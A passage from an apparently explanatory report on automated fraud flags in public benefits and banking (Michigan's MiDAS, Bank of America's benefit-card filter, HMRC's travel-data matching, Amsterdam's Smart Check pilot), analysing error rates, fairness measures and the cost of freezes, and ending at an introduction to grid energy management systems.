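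The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and then went back over the old ones. The best-known result, an error rate of 93%, applies to only one group of cases:

| Cases | Reviewed | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone, October 2013 to August 2015 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Flagged by the computer, with some staff involvement, same period | about 14,000 by May 2017 | about 44% |
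| All fraud penalties that people had not appealed, as of August 2017 | more than 62,000 | about 44,000 (70%) |

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact count for the first group and a total of 53,633 cases that MiDAS flagged in the period. The Associated Press (2017) reported the 44% when the agency was halfway through its second group of 28,000 cases. The 70% comes from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) and covers a wider set of cases, so it is not a correction of the 93%.

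Precision, as defined for card payments, was about 7% for fraud findings made by the computer alone and about 56% where staff had some part in the decision. Staff involvement may have helped, but more than four in ten of those accusations were still wrong. Staff may also have received different kinds of cases, in which case the gap is weak evidence of how good their checks were. A reversed finding does not always mean that the payments were correct, because fraud requires intent. A claimant who enters her earnings in the wrong week may owe some money back without having committed fraud.

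In August 2017 the state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. That is less than $500 for each of the 44,000 reversed cases, probably because many people had not yet paid what the state said they owed. Meanwhile, the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The agency's finances therefore gave no early warning of false findings, though this doesn't show that anyone wanted them.

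In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by making its new practices binding, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the state had seized, had brought a separate class action for damages in 2015 on behalf of people in his position. The state argued first that he had sued too late and then that the Michigan constitution gave him no right to damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

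Michigan kept MiDAS, but an employee now has to verify every fraud finding.

### Bank of America's filter on benefit cards

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states on prepaid debit cards. A cardholder who saw a withdrawal she had not made could file a notice of error, which federal law required the bank to investigate. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, describes how the bank handled these notices. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

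Until September 2020, an investigator might compare where the withdrawal was made with where the cardholder lived, look at footage from the cash machine, or call the cardholder. Notices surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank began running them through an automated filter with three indicators, which the published order does not name. If a notice met any of the three, the bank skipped the earlier checks.

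The bank then automatically concluded that no error had occurred, refused the refund, and froze the account. A cardholder who reported a $500 theft could lose access to the rest of the money on her card, and the bank would also reject her next benefit payment. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 California claims it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

Because of a fault, the bank failed to freeze flagged accounts between 4 October and 2 December 2020. When it discovered this, it froze most of them together on or about 17 December.

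Contesting a freeze was very hard. In California, which the CFPB describes in most detail, the bank wrote to cardholders that it had found fraudulent or suspicious activity but did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 it sent a second letter about the freeze several days after imposing it, but some people never received one. Call centre agents sometimes wrongly said that the state had ordered the freeze.

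To get their money back, Californians generally had to prove their identity again to the state's Employment Development Department. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank introduced the filter without telling the department, although the two were in contact at least weekly that summer. Until March 2021 the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

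On 18 March 2021 the bank switched from freezing accounts to blocking cards. A block also stopped all transactions, but cardholders could lift it by proving their identity to the bank itself. The bank could presumably have offered this option from the start.

The CFPB found that the bank knew or should have known, before it began using the filter, that the filter would make mistakes. It cites an internal presentation from September 2020 in which the bank acknowledged that deciding whether accounts were fraudulent would take a detailed review of each one, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". Cardholders sued the bank in early 2021, and on 8 June it stopped relying on the filter alone, more than a year before the regulators issued their findings.

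According to the CFPB, the bank used the filter to reject about 188,000 notices from people it had wrongly refused. The order does not give the number of notices the filter rejected correctly, so the filter's precision is unknown. In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, the bureau describes the filter as a simple set of flags with a low bar for freezing benefits.

On 14 July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank also had to refund the withdrawals it had wrongly refused to cover and pay each affected cardholder a lump sum for the harm of the freeze. People who had lost more could submit evidence to an independent administrator, and the bank could not make anyone give up the right to sue in return for payment. The CFPB puts the total harm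 at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The CFPB also banned the bank from rejecting a notice or freezing one of these accounts solely because of an automated filter. The OCC required a committee to oversee the card programme, according to regreport.info's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022).

The OCC announced the termination of its order on 18 June 2026, and Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, confirms that it was the one about benefit cards. In an August news release, the OCC (2026) says it ends an order when a bank has complied, when the remaining requirements have become outdated, or when it moves them into a new action, so the termination doesn't prove that the bank met every requirement.

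The status of the CFPB's order is less clear. It is set to run until at least July 2027, but the bureau can end it early, as it did in September 2025 with a similar order against U.S. Bank. That bank had also frozen unemployment cards without giving people an adequate way to prove their identity. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a memo by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, counts at least 23 settled cases in which the bureau has ended or changed its orders under its current leadership. The three groups campaign against this policy, but the CFPB's own records also show the U.S. Bank termination.

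### Child benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. To find people who had moved abroad without reporting it, HMRC had the Home Office compare child benefit records with airline passenger data. If the data showed a claimant leaving the UK and not returning for more than 12 weeks, HMRC received a match.

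This was data matching, in which software compared two sets of records and applied a fixed limit. It may well not count as AI, since the EU's guidelines exclude basic data processing. The same is probably true of Bank of America's three indicators and much of MiDAS. But a learned model would have had the same gaps in its data.

Those gaps were large. Airlines send the data before departure, so it includes people who booked a flight and never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed not to have returned, as did people from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border.

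HMRC knew that the travel data had limits. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked HMRC's payroll (PAYE) records for signs that claimants were still working in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's official investigation, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), this check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. Of the 3,656 claimants whose payments HMRC then suspended, it judged 61% ineligible.

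HMRC dropped the payroll check before the wider rollout in August 2025 because the experienced staff were not available and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The Home Office data also covered the past five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, HMRC questioned some people about absences from before their child was born.

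HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making, because its staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. But the procedure was for staff to suspend payment as soon as they opened an enquiry, and they opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October. Staff who follow that procedure for thousands of matches a week do little to protect eligible families.

Claimants learned of the suspension from a letter that gave them a month to prove they lived in the UK. HMRC asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary of medical records. For trips to most European countries, probably the majority of cases, the letter was 14 pages long and contained more than 70 questions. If claimants did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit. They could then ask HMRC to reconsider and, after that, appeal.

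The problem came to light because claimants called HMRC and contacted journalists and members of parliament. Calls rose faster than enquiries from early October, and The Detail and the Guardian reported on the families' cases. HMRC mostly measured fraud found and losses prevented. It also tracked complaints about child benefit as a whole, but these did not rise, because 23,794 cases are a tiny share of 6.9 million. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October but opened more than 5,000 further enquiries with immediate suspension before it stopped at the end of the month.

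By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of the 23,794 families, or about 14,000, as eligible and 38% as ineligible. The other 3% of cases were still open. Laleye (2025), in *HMRC warning*, reported a slightly higher earlier count from a minister's answer to parliament, with 14,994 families, or 63%, eligible at the end of November. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives a figure of just over 8,000, which may leave out the 5,327 families whose payments HMRC restored automatically after checking payroll records.

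The 59% is not an exact error rate either. In November HMRC began to let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so it may have cleared some who had left. It also ended payments to people who never answered, some of whom may have been eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up on the form. As with declined card payments, the organisation's procedure affected which cases it recorded as fraud.

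The missing payroll check explains only part of the failure. Keeping the check would have spared roughly the 5,327 families, but nearly 9,000 other eligible families would still have had their payments suspended. Even in the pilot, about four in ten suspensions affected people whom HMRC then found eligible. HMRC went ahead because the pilot had found fraud or error in a larger share of cases than its other child benefit checks, which found it in half. HMRC's equality assessment described the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden".

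HMRC apologised, gave people four more weeks to respond, and backdated the payments it restored. It had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. The low total is weak evidence for HMRC's conclusion that the harm was limited, because a parent who has just spent weeks collecting bank statements and medical records may not want to start another claim.

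The auditors found that no senior official was responsible for the project and that working-level staff had dropped the payroll check without formally assessing the risks. They still encouraged HMRC to keep using such data. The project restarted in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now begins with a payroll check, uses ferry and rail records, and excludes Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland. Every family has a month to respond before anything is suspended.

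### Why agencies act before they are sure

Fraud against these programmes was real, and flagging too few claims can also be very expensive. Michigan is the clearest example, because the same agency made the opposite mistake a few years later. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reports that an audit found the state had overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims the agency should have flagged for review. The Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* reports that the agency had switched off a fraud detection tool for part of that period. The governor then ordered it to use one consistently.

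In the UK, HMRC estimated that child benefit fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of child benefit spending. The first rollout went badly, but HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million before costs.

But the auditors in Michigan wanted a person to review suspicious claims before the agency paid them. MiDAS had, in effect, convicted people without that review. Evidence that an agency should have flagged more claims is therefore a weak argument for letting a flag alone decide the outcome.

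A criminal with a stolen card or a benefit account in someone else's name can empty it within hours, so freezing an account before investigating can make sense. This was part of Bank of America's problem in 2020, but its filter both refused refunds and froze accounts. Refusing a refund already protected the bank from a false claim, so the freeze added protection only for the money still in the account, and in many cases that money belonged to the person who had reported the theft.

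Child benefit overpayments build up slowly. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one, four more weeks of payments cost about £108 for one child or £180 for two. HMRC found roughly 9,000 ineligible families in the first rollout. Paying them all for another four weeks would have cost between £1 million and £1.6 million, less than 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have reclaimed some of it. The delay would have given 14,000 eligible families a month to reply before they lost any income.

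The case for speed is even weaker for MiDAS. It mostly looked for money that the state had already paid out, so another month of checking would have cost the state very little.

### What a freeze costs a household

The threshold formula for card payments, C / (C + L), also applies to freezing an account. But C, the cost of a wrong flag, depends here on how long the freeze lasts and what else the household has to live on.

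Suppose a thief could still take L = $1,000 if the bank leaves the account open. A wrong freeze that the bank fixes within a day may cost the customer $50 in trouble, so freezing is justified when the probability of fraud is above about 5%. If the freeze lasts a month and she runs up $500 in late fees and interest, the threshold rises to 33%. If she falls behind on a loan and loses a car worth $5,000, it rises to 83%, and few simple flags are that reliable.

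The CFPB found that cardholders went weeks and sometimes months without their benefits, and that some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. People on unemployment benefit have just lost their wages, so the benefit may be their only income. Child benefit goes to families at almost every income level, and many could manage for two months without it, but the poorest may be unable to pay the rent. A critic quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* warned that even a short suspension could lead to missed rent, debt or reliance on food banks.

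An average also hides these differences. If 95 of 100 wrongly frozen households lose $50 each and five lose $5,000 each, the average cost is about $300, and the threshold is 23%. A bank using this threshold for everyone would freeze the accounts of the five most fragile households far too readily. It usually can't identify those households from a fraud score, though it would often know that an account receives only benefits.

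As with card payments, the bank that sets the threshold bears little of this harm unless a regulator or court later makes it compensate the customer.

Shortening the freeze is therefore often cheaper than improving the flag. In the example, cutting the freeze from a month to a day lowers the cost of a mistake by 90% without changing the model. Bank of America shortened many cases by checking people's identity itself, and HMRC did so by looking at payroll records it already had.

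### When a bank may not give its reasons

Banks sometimes have a legal reason for saying little about a frozen account. They must report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and the law often forbids them to reveal the report, because a criminal who knew about it could move the money or destroy evidence. In the US, a bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. In the UK, bank staff can commit an offence by disclosing a report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation.

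UK law can also require the bank to wait. If it asks the National Crime Agency for consent to a suspicious transaction, the agency has seven working days to answer. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait a further 31 days, which a court can extend. During that time the bank may be unable to release the money or tell the customer why.

The secrecy rules cover the suspicion and the report. They do not generally prevent a bank from telling a customer that it has restricted her account, which documents it needs, or where she can complain. They also do not explain why Bank of America's letters in California mentioned suspicious activity but not the freeze. HMRC told families what it suspected them of.

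Secrecy makes it harder to correct a mistake. The Irish Times describes a couple who found at a supermarket till that neither of them could pay for €30 of groceries. Revolut, an online bank, had blocked their joint and personal accounts and planned to close them. The couple sent payslips and other documents but lost their appeal after four or five days. When the newspaper contacted Revolut, the bank reversed its decision within days and apologised, but said it could not, for legal reasons, reveal what its controls had flagged. Revolut mentioned both its models and a mistake by its internal team, so it is unclear whether a model was to blame.

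Other freezes last much longer. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who says Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 in it. He was still trying to get the money back 18 months later and is suing the bank. No public information shows whether software, an employee or a legal order started the freeze.

In the Irish case, the successful review came from outside the bank. An appeal is hard to win when the customer doesn't know what she has to disprove, so the reviewer needs to see the evidence she can't. A bank can arrange this without telling her anything by giving the file to an employee who had no part in the first decision. An independent ombudsman with access to the file could also review the case, but it too would have to keep the reasons secret.

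### Who goes without money during the investigation

US law partly addresses this problem for disputed withdrawals. A bank has ten business days to investigate a notice of error, or up to 45 days (90 in some cases) if it first credits the disputed amount to the customer's account. The customer then has money to live on during the investigation, and the bank has a reason to finish quickly. According to the CFPB, Bank of America missed these deadlines in some California cases and gave the credit late or not at all.

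Banks can lose money on provisional credit because some notices are false, and a person who files one can spend the money before the bank finds out. When notices surge, as they did in 2020, a bank may face thousands of such claims at once. It could limit the loss by crediting only part of a large claim at first, although the present rule would not always allow this. Freezing the whole account puts the entire burden of the delay on customers, including those who were robbed.

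For benefits, an agency can achieve the same result by continuing to pay while it asks questions. HMRC tried this with about 370 families at the end of October 2025 and made it standard procedure in March 2026. It makes most sense when payments are small and regular and the agency knows whom it is paying. When a new claim may use a stolen identity, the agency could lose thousands of dollars to someone it will never find, so it has better reason to hold the first payment until it has checked the claimant's identity.

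## Amsterdam's test of a welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, its fraud model for welfare applications, far more carefully than Michigan, Bank of America or HMRC tested their software, and then decided not to use it. The city began designing the model in 2019, tried it on real applications in 2023 and stopped that November.

Much of the public evidence comes from a 2025 investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this a first, as far as the journalists know.

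### Why the city wanted a model

A caseworker in Amsterdam reviews every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. But missed errors also hurt applicants, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

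The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Amsterdam had previously used the Fraud Scorecard, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used this tool, which consisted of a spreadsheet and a script.

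Officials also had the childcare-benefits scandal in mind. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned. Amnesty International (2023) considers the tax authority's algorithm discriminatory and one of the causes of the scandal.

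### How Smart Check worked

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. In its basic form, it learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Logistic regression multiplies each feature x by a fixed weight. In this model, each f is a curve, so a second address might raise the score a lot and a fifth hardly at all. Staff can see how much each feature contributed to the score.

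The 15 features included the applicant's assets, her earlier benefits and the number of addresses she had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. But leaving out an attribute doesn't remove its influence. If migrants have moved more often than other residents, the number of addresses still carries information about migration. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, gives an example of another risk, in which an algorithm treats someone as too wealthy for benefits because the city hasn't updated its data on her assets.

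The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee then checked whether the application warranted an investigation. If so, a colleague investigated, and someone from another department made the final decision. Staff received training and instructions on avoiding automation bias, and they could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. Unlike in Michigan's MiDAS, a flag alone could not cause anyone to lose their benefit.

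The training data were the weakest part of the design. They were 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

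Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
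| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

A model that makes mistakes usually can't be fair on all of these measures. The false positive share equals the share flagged times the false discovery rate. It also equals the share of applicants not worth investigating times the false positive rate. Two groups can therefore have equal results on every line of the table only if the same share of each group is not worth investigating. The figures imply that this share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, though the difference may partly reflect past investigators' prejudices.

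The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate mostly measures the efficiency of the predictions.

### Bias tests and reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

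The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. By comparison, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested in code whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias.

To reduce the bias by nationality, the team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If each labelled non-Western case counts as 5/6 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases counts as 5/4, the weighted group has 50 of each. Swapping the two weights does the same for the Western group. The model is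 then less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. The city's actual weights raised and lowered the same kinds of cases as in this example.

After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals were almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

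### Reviewers approved, benefit recipients objected

The consulting firm Deloitte, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights and described it in the public register. It did both before the EU adopted the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems cover benefit systems.

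In the autumn of 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. They met with it twice more. In response to the council's criticism, the city reduced the number of variables and removed age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, because the experiment affected people's fundamental rights. It considered the model disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

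That low base rate is a good argument, because if a model catches 80% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others, only about one flag in five is correct. But Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so its base rate was probably higher.

The city went ahead with the project even though the council had wanted it stopped. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city later credited the council with "valuable input" but did not mention its objection. Better consultation might not have changed the opposition to the project. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that benefit recipients fundamentally reject AI in welfare decisions, and that even a right of appeal would raise their trust only slightly.

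Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city and former director of Bits of Freedom, warned officials that a model reweighted to treat migrants fairly overall could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

### The live pilot

The pilot lasted from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

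Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The share of flags that were justified barely changed. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor MIT Technology Review gives the exact share, but if more than half of earlier investigations found nothing wrong, it was probably below 50% for Smart Check too.

The bias also changed direction. This table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often:

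| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men | Men | Women (by 22%) |
| Parenthood | No figure | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

In the pilot, the model disadvantaged women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had. This might be a coincidence, but applications from these groups could also have differed in some way that caused both the model and the caseworkers to make mistakes, or the staff who checked the flags could have judged those applications differently.

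It is unclear how directly the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no comparison was possible. The city's register entry may explain the difference, since it says staff checked the model's flags. Such checks show which flags were wrong, but not which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model.

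The model probably flagged too many applications because the threshold was too low. In the training data, where roughly half of the cases were investigation-worthy, a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27. If the true share among live applications was 7%, and they differed from the training cases in no other way, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.096, a probability of only 9%. To flag only applications with at least an even chance of being investigation-worthy, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93. Lighthouse Reports also considers the threshold too low and easy to fix, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

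Some of that bias could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, or about 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated both sexes identically, a gap at least that large would appear in about 15% of such pilots.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted perhaps 12 more months to improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

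### How equal error rates can come apart

A model can have the same false positive rate for two groups in old data and different rates in live use, even if nobody changes it. Suppose that some applications not worth investigating are simple and the rest are complicated, for example because the applicant has had several addresses. The model wrongly flags 10% of the simple ones and 50% of the complicated ones, whatever the applicant's nationality.

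| | Complicated, old data | Wrongly flagged, old data | Complicated, live | Wrongly flagged, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 50% | 30% | 40% | 26% |
| Non-Dutch | 50% | 30% | 20% | 18% |

In live use, the wrongful-flag rate for Dutch applicants is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%. This makes them 44% more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, although the model passed the test on old data perfectly. The old data contain only people whom caseworkers chose to investigate, and caseworkers tend to choose complicated cases, so the mix of cases among all applicants can be quite different.

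The city's measure, the false positive share, can become unequal between groups even if their false positive rates stay equal. If the rate is 20% for both groups and half of each group in the old data was not worth investigating, the false positive share is 10% for both. If the rate stays at 20% in live use, but 95% of Dutch and 80% of non-Dutch applicants are not worth investigating, the shares become 19% and 16%.

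Reweighting adds another risk, because the size of its correction depends on the gap between groups in the old data. If the gap is smaller among live applicants, the same correction is too strong and disadvantages the other group. This would fit what happened in Amsterdam, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

### Did the assurance work?

The city set out what the model had to achieve, tested it under real conditions and stopped when it failed. On this reading, the assurance worked. A few hundred people at most may have faced a needless investigation, compared with tens of thousands of false accusations in the childcare-benefits scandal. The tests also revealed a bias among caseworkers that nobody had measured before.

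The pilot was worth running because the earlier checks had given the wrong answer. In its register entry, the city still claims what it believed before the pilot, that Smart Check selects applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. A test on live applications shows how the model performs on current applicants and how staff use it, which historical data can't show, but it also exposes people to the model's mistakes. The city could have learned much of this by scoring new applications in the background while caseworkers kept deciding whom to investigate.

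Critics believe the city should never have given this task to a model. De Zwart said Amsterdam had used every responsible-AI tool on "fundamentally a bad idea", because data about the past can't predict a person's future behaviour. Amnesty International considers it almost impossible to build such systems without bias, and the subtitle of its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling a smokescreen for structural discrimination. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews public algorithms, would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

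Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers who have their own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process was discriminatory, but she doesn't see that as a reason to automate it.

The pilot shows that the city could stop a bad model, but it is weak evidence that no model would work. The wrong threshold alone could explain the excess flags. The subjective labels are a more serious problem, because a model trained on investigators' inconsistent judgments will reproduce them at any threshold.

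A better test could settle part of the dispute. Two investigators could label the same files without seeing each other's answers or the model's score. If they often disagreed, a model would have little to learn from their labels. If they mostly agreed, the city could correct the threshold and compare the model with caseworkers and random selection on the same new applications. Investigators would also have to check a random sample of the applications that no method flagged, to find out what each method missed.

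The test would need about 6,000 applications, more than the pilot had, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the example, 98 women against 80 men. At the pilot's pace, that would take roughly a year, close to the extra time de Koning wanted. If the model found more errors with fewer investigations and the gaps between groups stayed small, the 2023 failure would look like a fixable mistake. If the gaps kept changing direction, the critics would have a much stronger case. De Zwart's objection that the city should not judge people in this way at all does not depend on the results.

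### What Amsterdam and other agencies did next

Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. The city council abolished the Participation Council in 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). No public source links the abolition to Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) requires that clients or their representatives hold at least six of up to twelve seats on the current Advisory Council.

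The city still uses other algorithms. In October 2023, it told the local audit office that giving up algorithms would be neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Since July 2025, it has used a tool to select requests for tax relief that qualify, with an employee making the final decision (Algorithm Register, *Discharge advice tool*). An older system supports the city's effort to get everyone who is eligible for low-income schemes to use them (Algorithm Register, *DIAfragma*). De Zwart has similarly suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Mistakes in such systems can still deprive people of help, but they don't start a fraud investigation.

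Rotterdam suspended its welfare-fraud model, which Lighthouse Reports had found to be biased against women, parents and people whose first language is not Dutch. A January 2023 data protection assessment by the city (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023) covers the pilot phase of an algorithm for re-examining benefit recipients. In September, after the Dutch data protection authority had raised concerns, the city denied that it was working or had worked on a new version of the model, but the assessment shows that it had at least planned one.

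## Grid control-room software in the 2003 and 2020 power cuts

A grid operator can't give up its software as easily as Amsterdam could drop Smart Check and go back to caseworkers, because nobody can follow thousands of changing measurements unaided. Operators rely on software called an energy management system to monitor the network, estimate its state and plan actions. A few of its functions adjust power stations directly, but most only provide information and advice to operators.

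During both the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada and the California outages of August 2020, people relied on software or forecasts that gave no warning, were out of date or were wrong. Machine learning caused neither event, but machine-learned components now do some of the same jobs.

### How an energy management system works

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how control rooms monitor the current state of the grid and operate its equipment. Units at power stations and substations measure conditions such as the voltage on a line or whether a switch is open, and send the readings to the control room at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. The same system, known as SCADA, carries commands back to the equipment.

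Alarms draw the operators' attention to changes. A status alarm means that a switch or other device has changed position, and a limit alarm means that a voltage or power flow has passed a set threshold.

Meters have errors, and some places have no meter. A state estimator therefore combines the readings with a mathematical model of the network and looks for the state that fits them best. The usual method is to minimise

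J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here x is the state of the network, zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what the meter should show if the state is x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Suppose meters show 100 MW flowing into a substation and 60 MW and 46 MW flowing out. These readings can't all be right, because 106 MW can't leave if only 100 MW arrives. If the meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 102 MW in, and 58 MW and 44 MW out.

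The estimator also needs an accurate record of which lines are working. Suppose two identical lines together carry 600 MW between two towns, and one fails. The meters now show 600 MW and 0 MW, but in a model that still includes both lines, the flows must be equal. The model's best fit is 300 MW on each line, which is 300 MW away from both readings. Engineers can see from the large mismatch that something is wrong, but operators have no usable estimate until the engineers correct the model.

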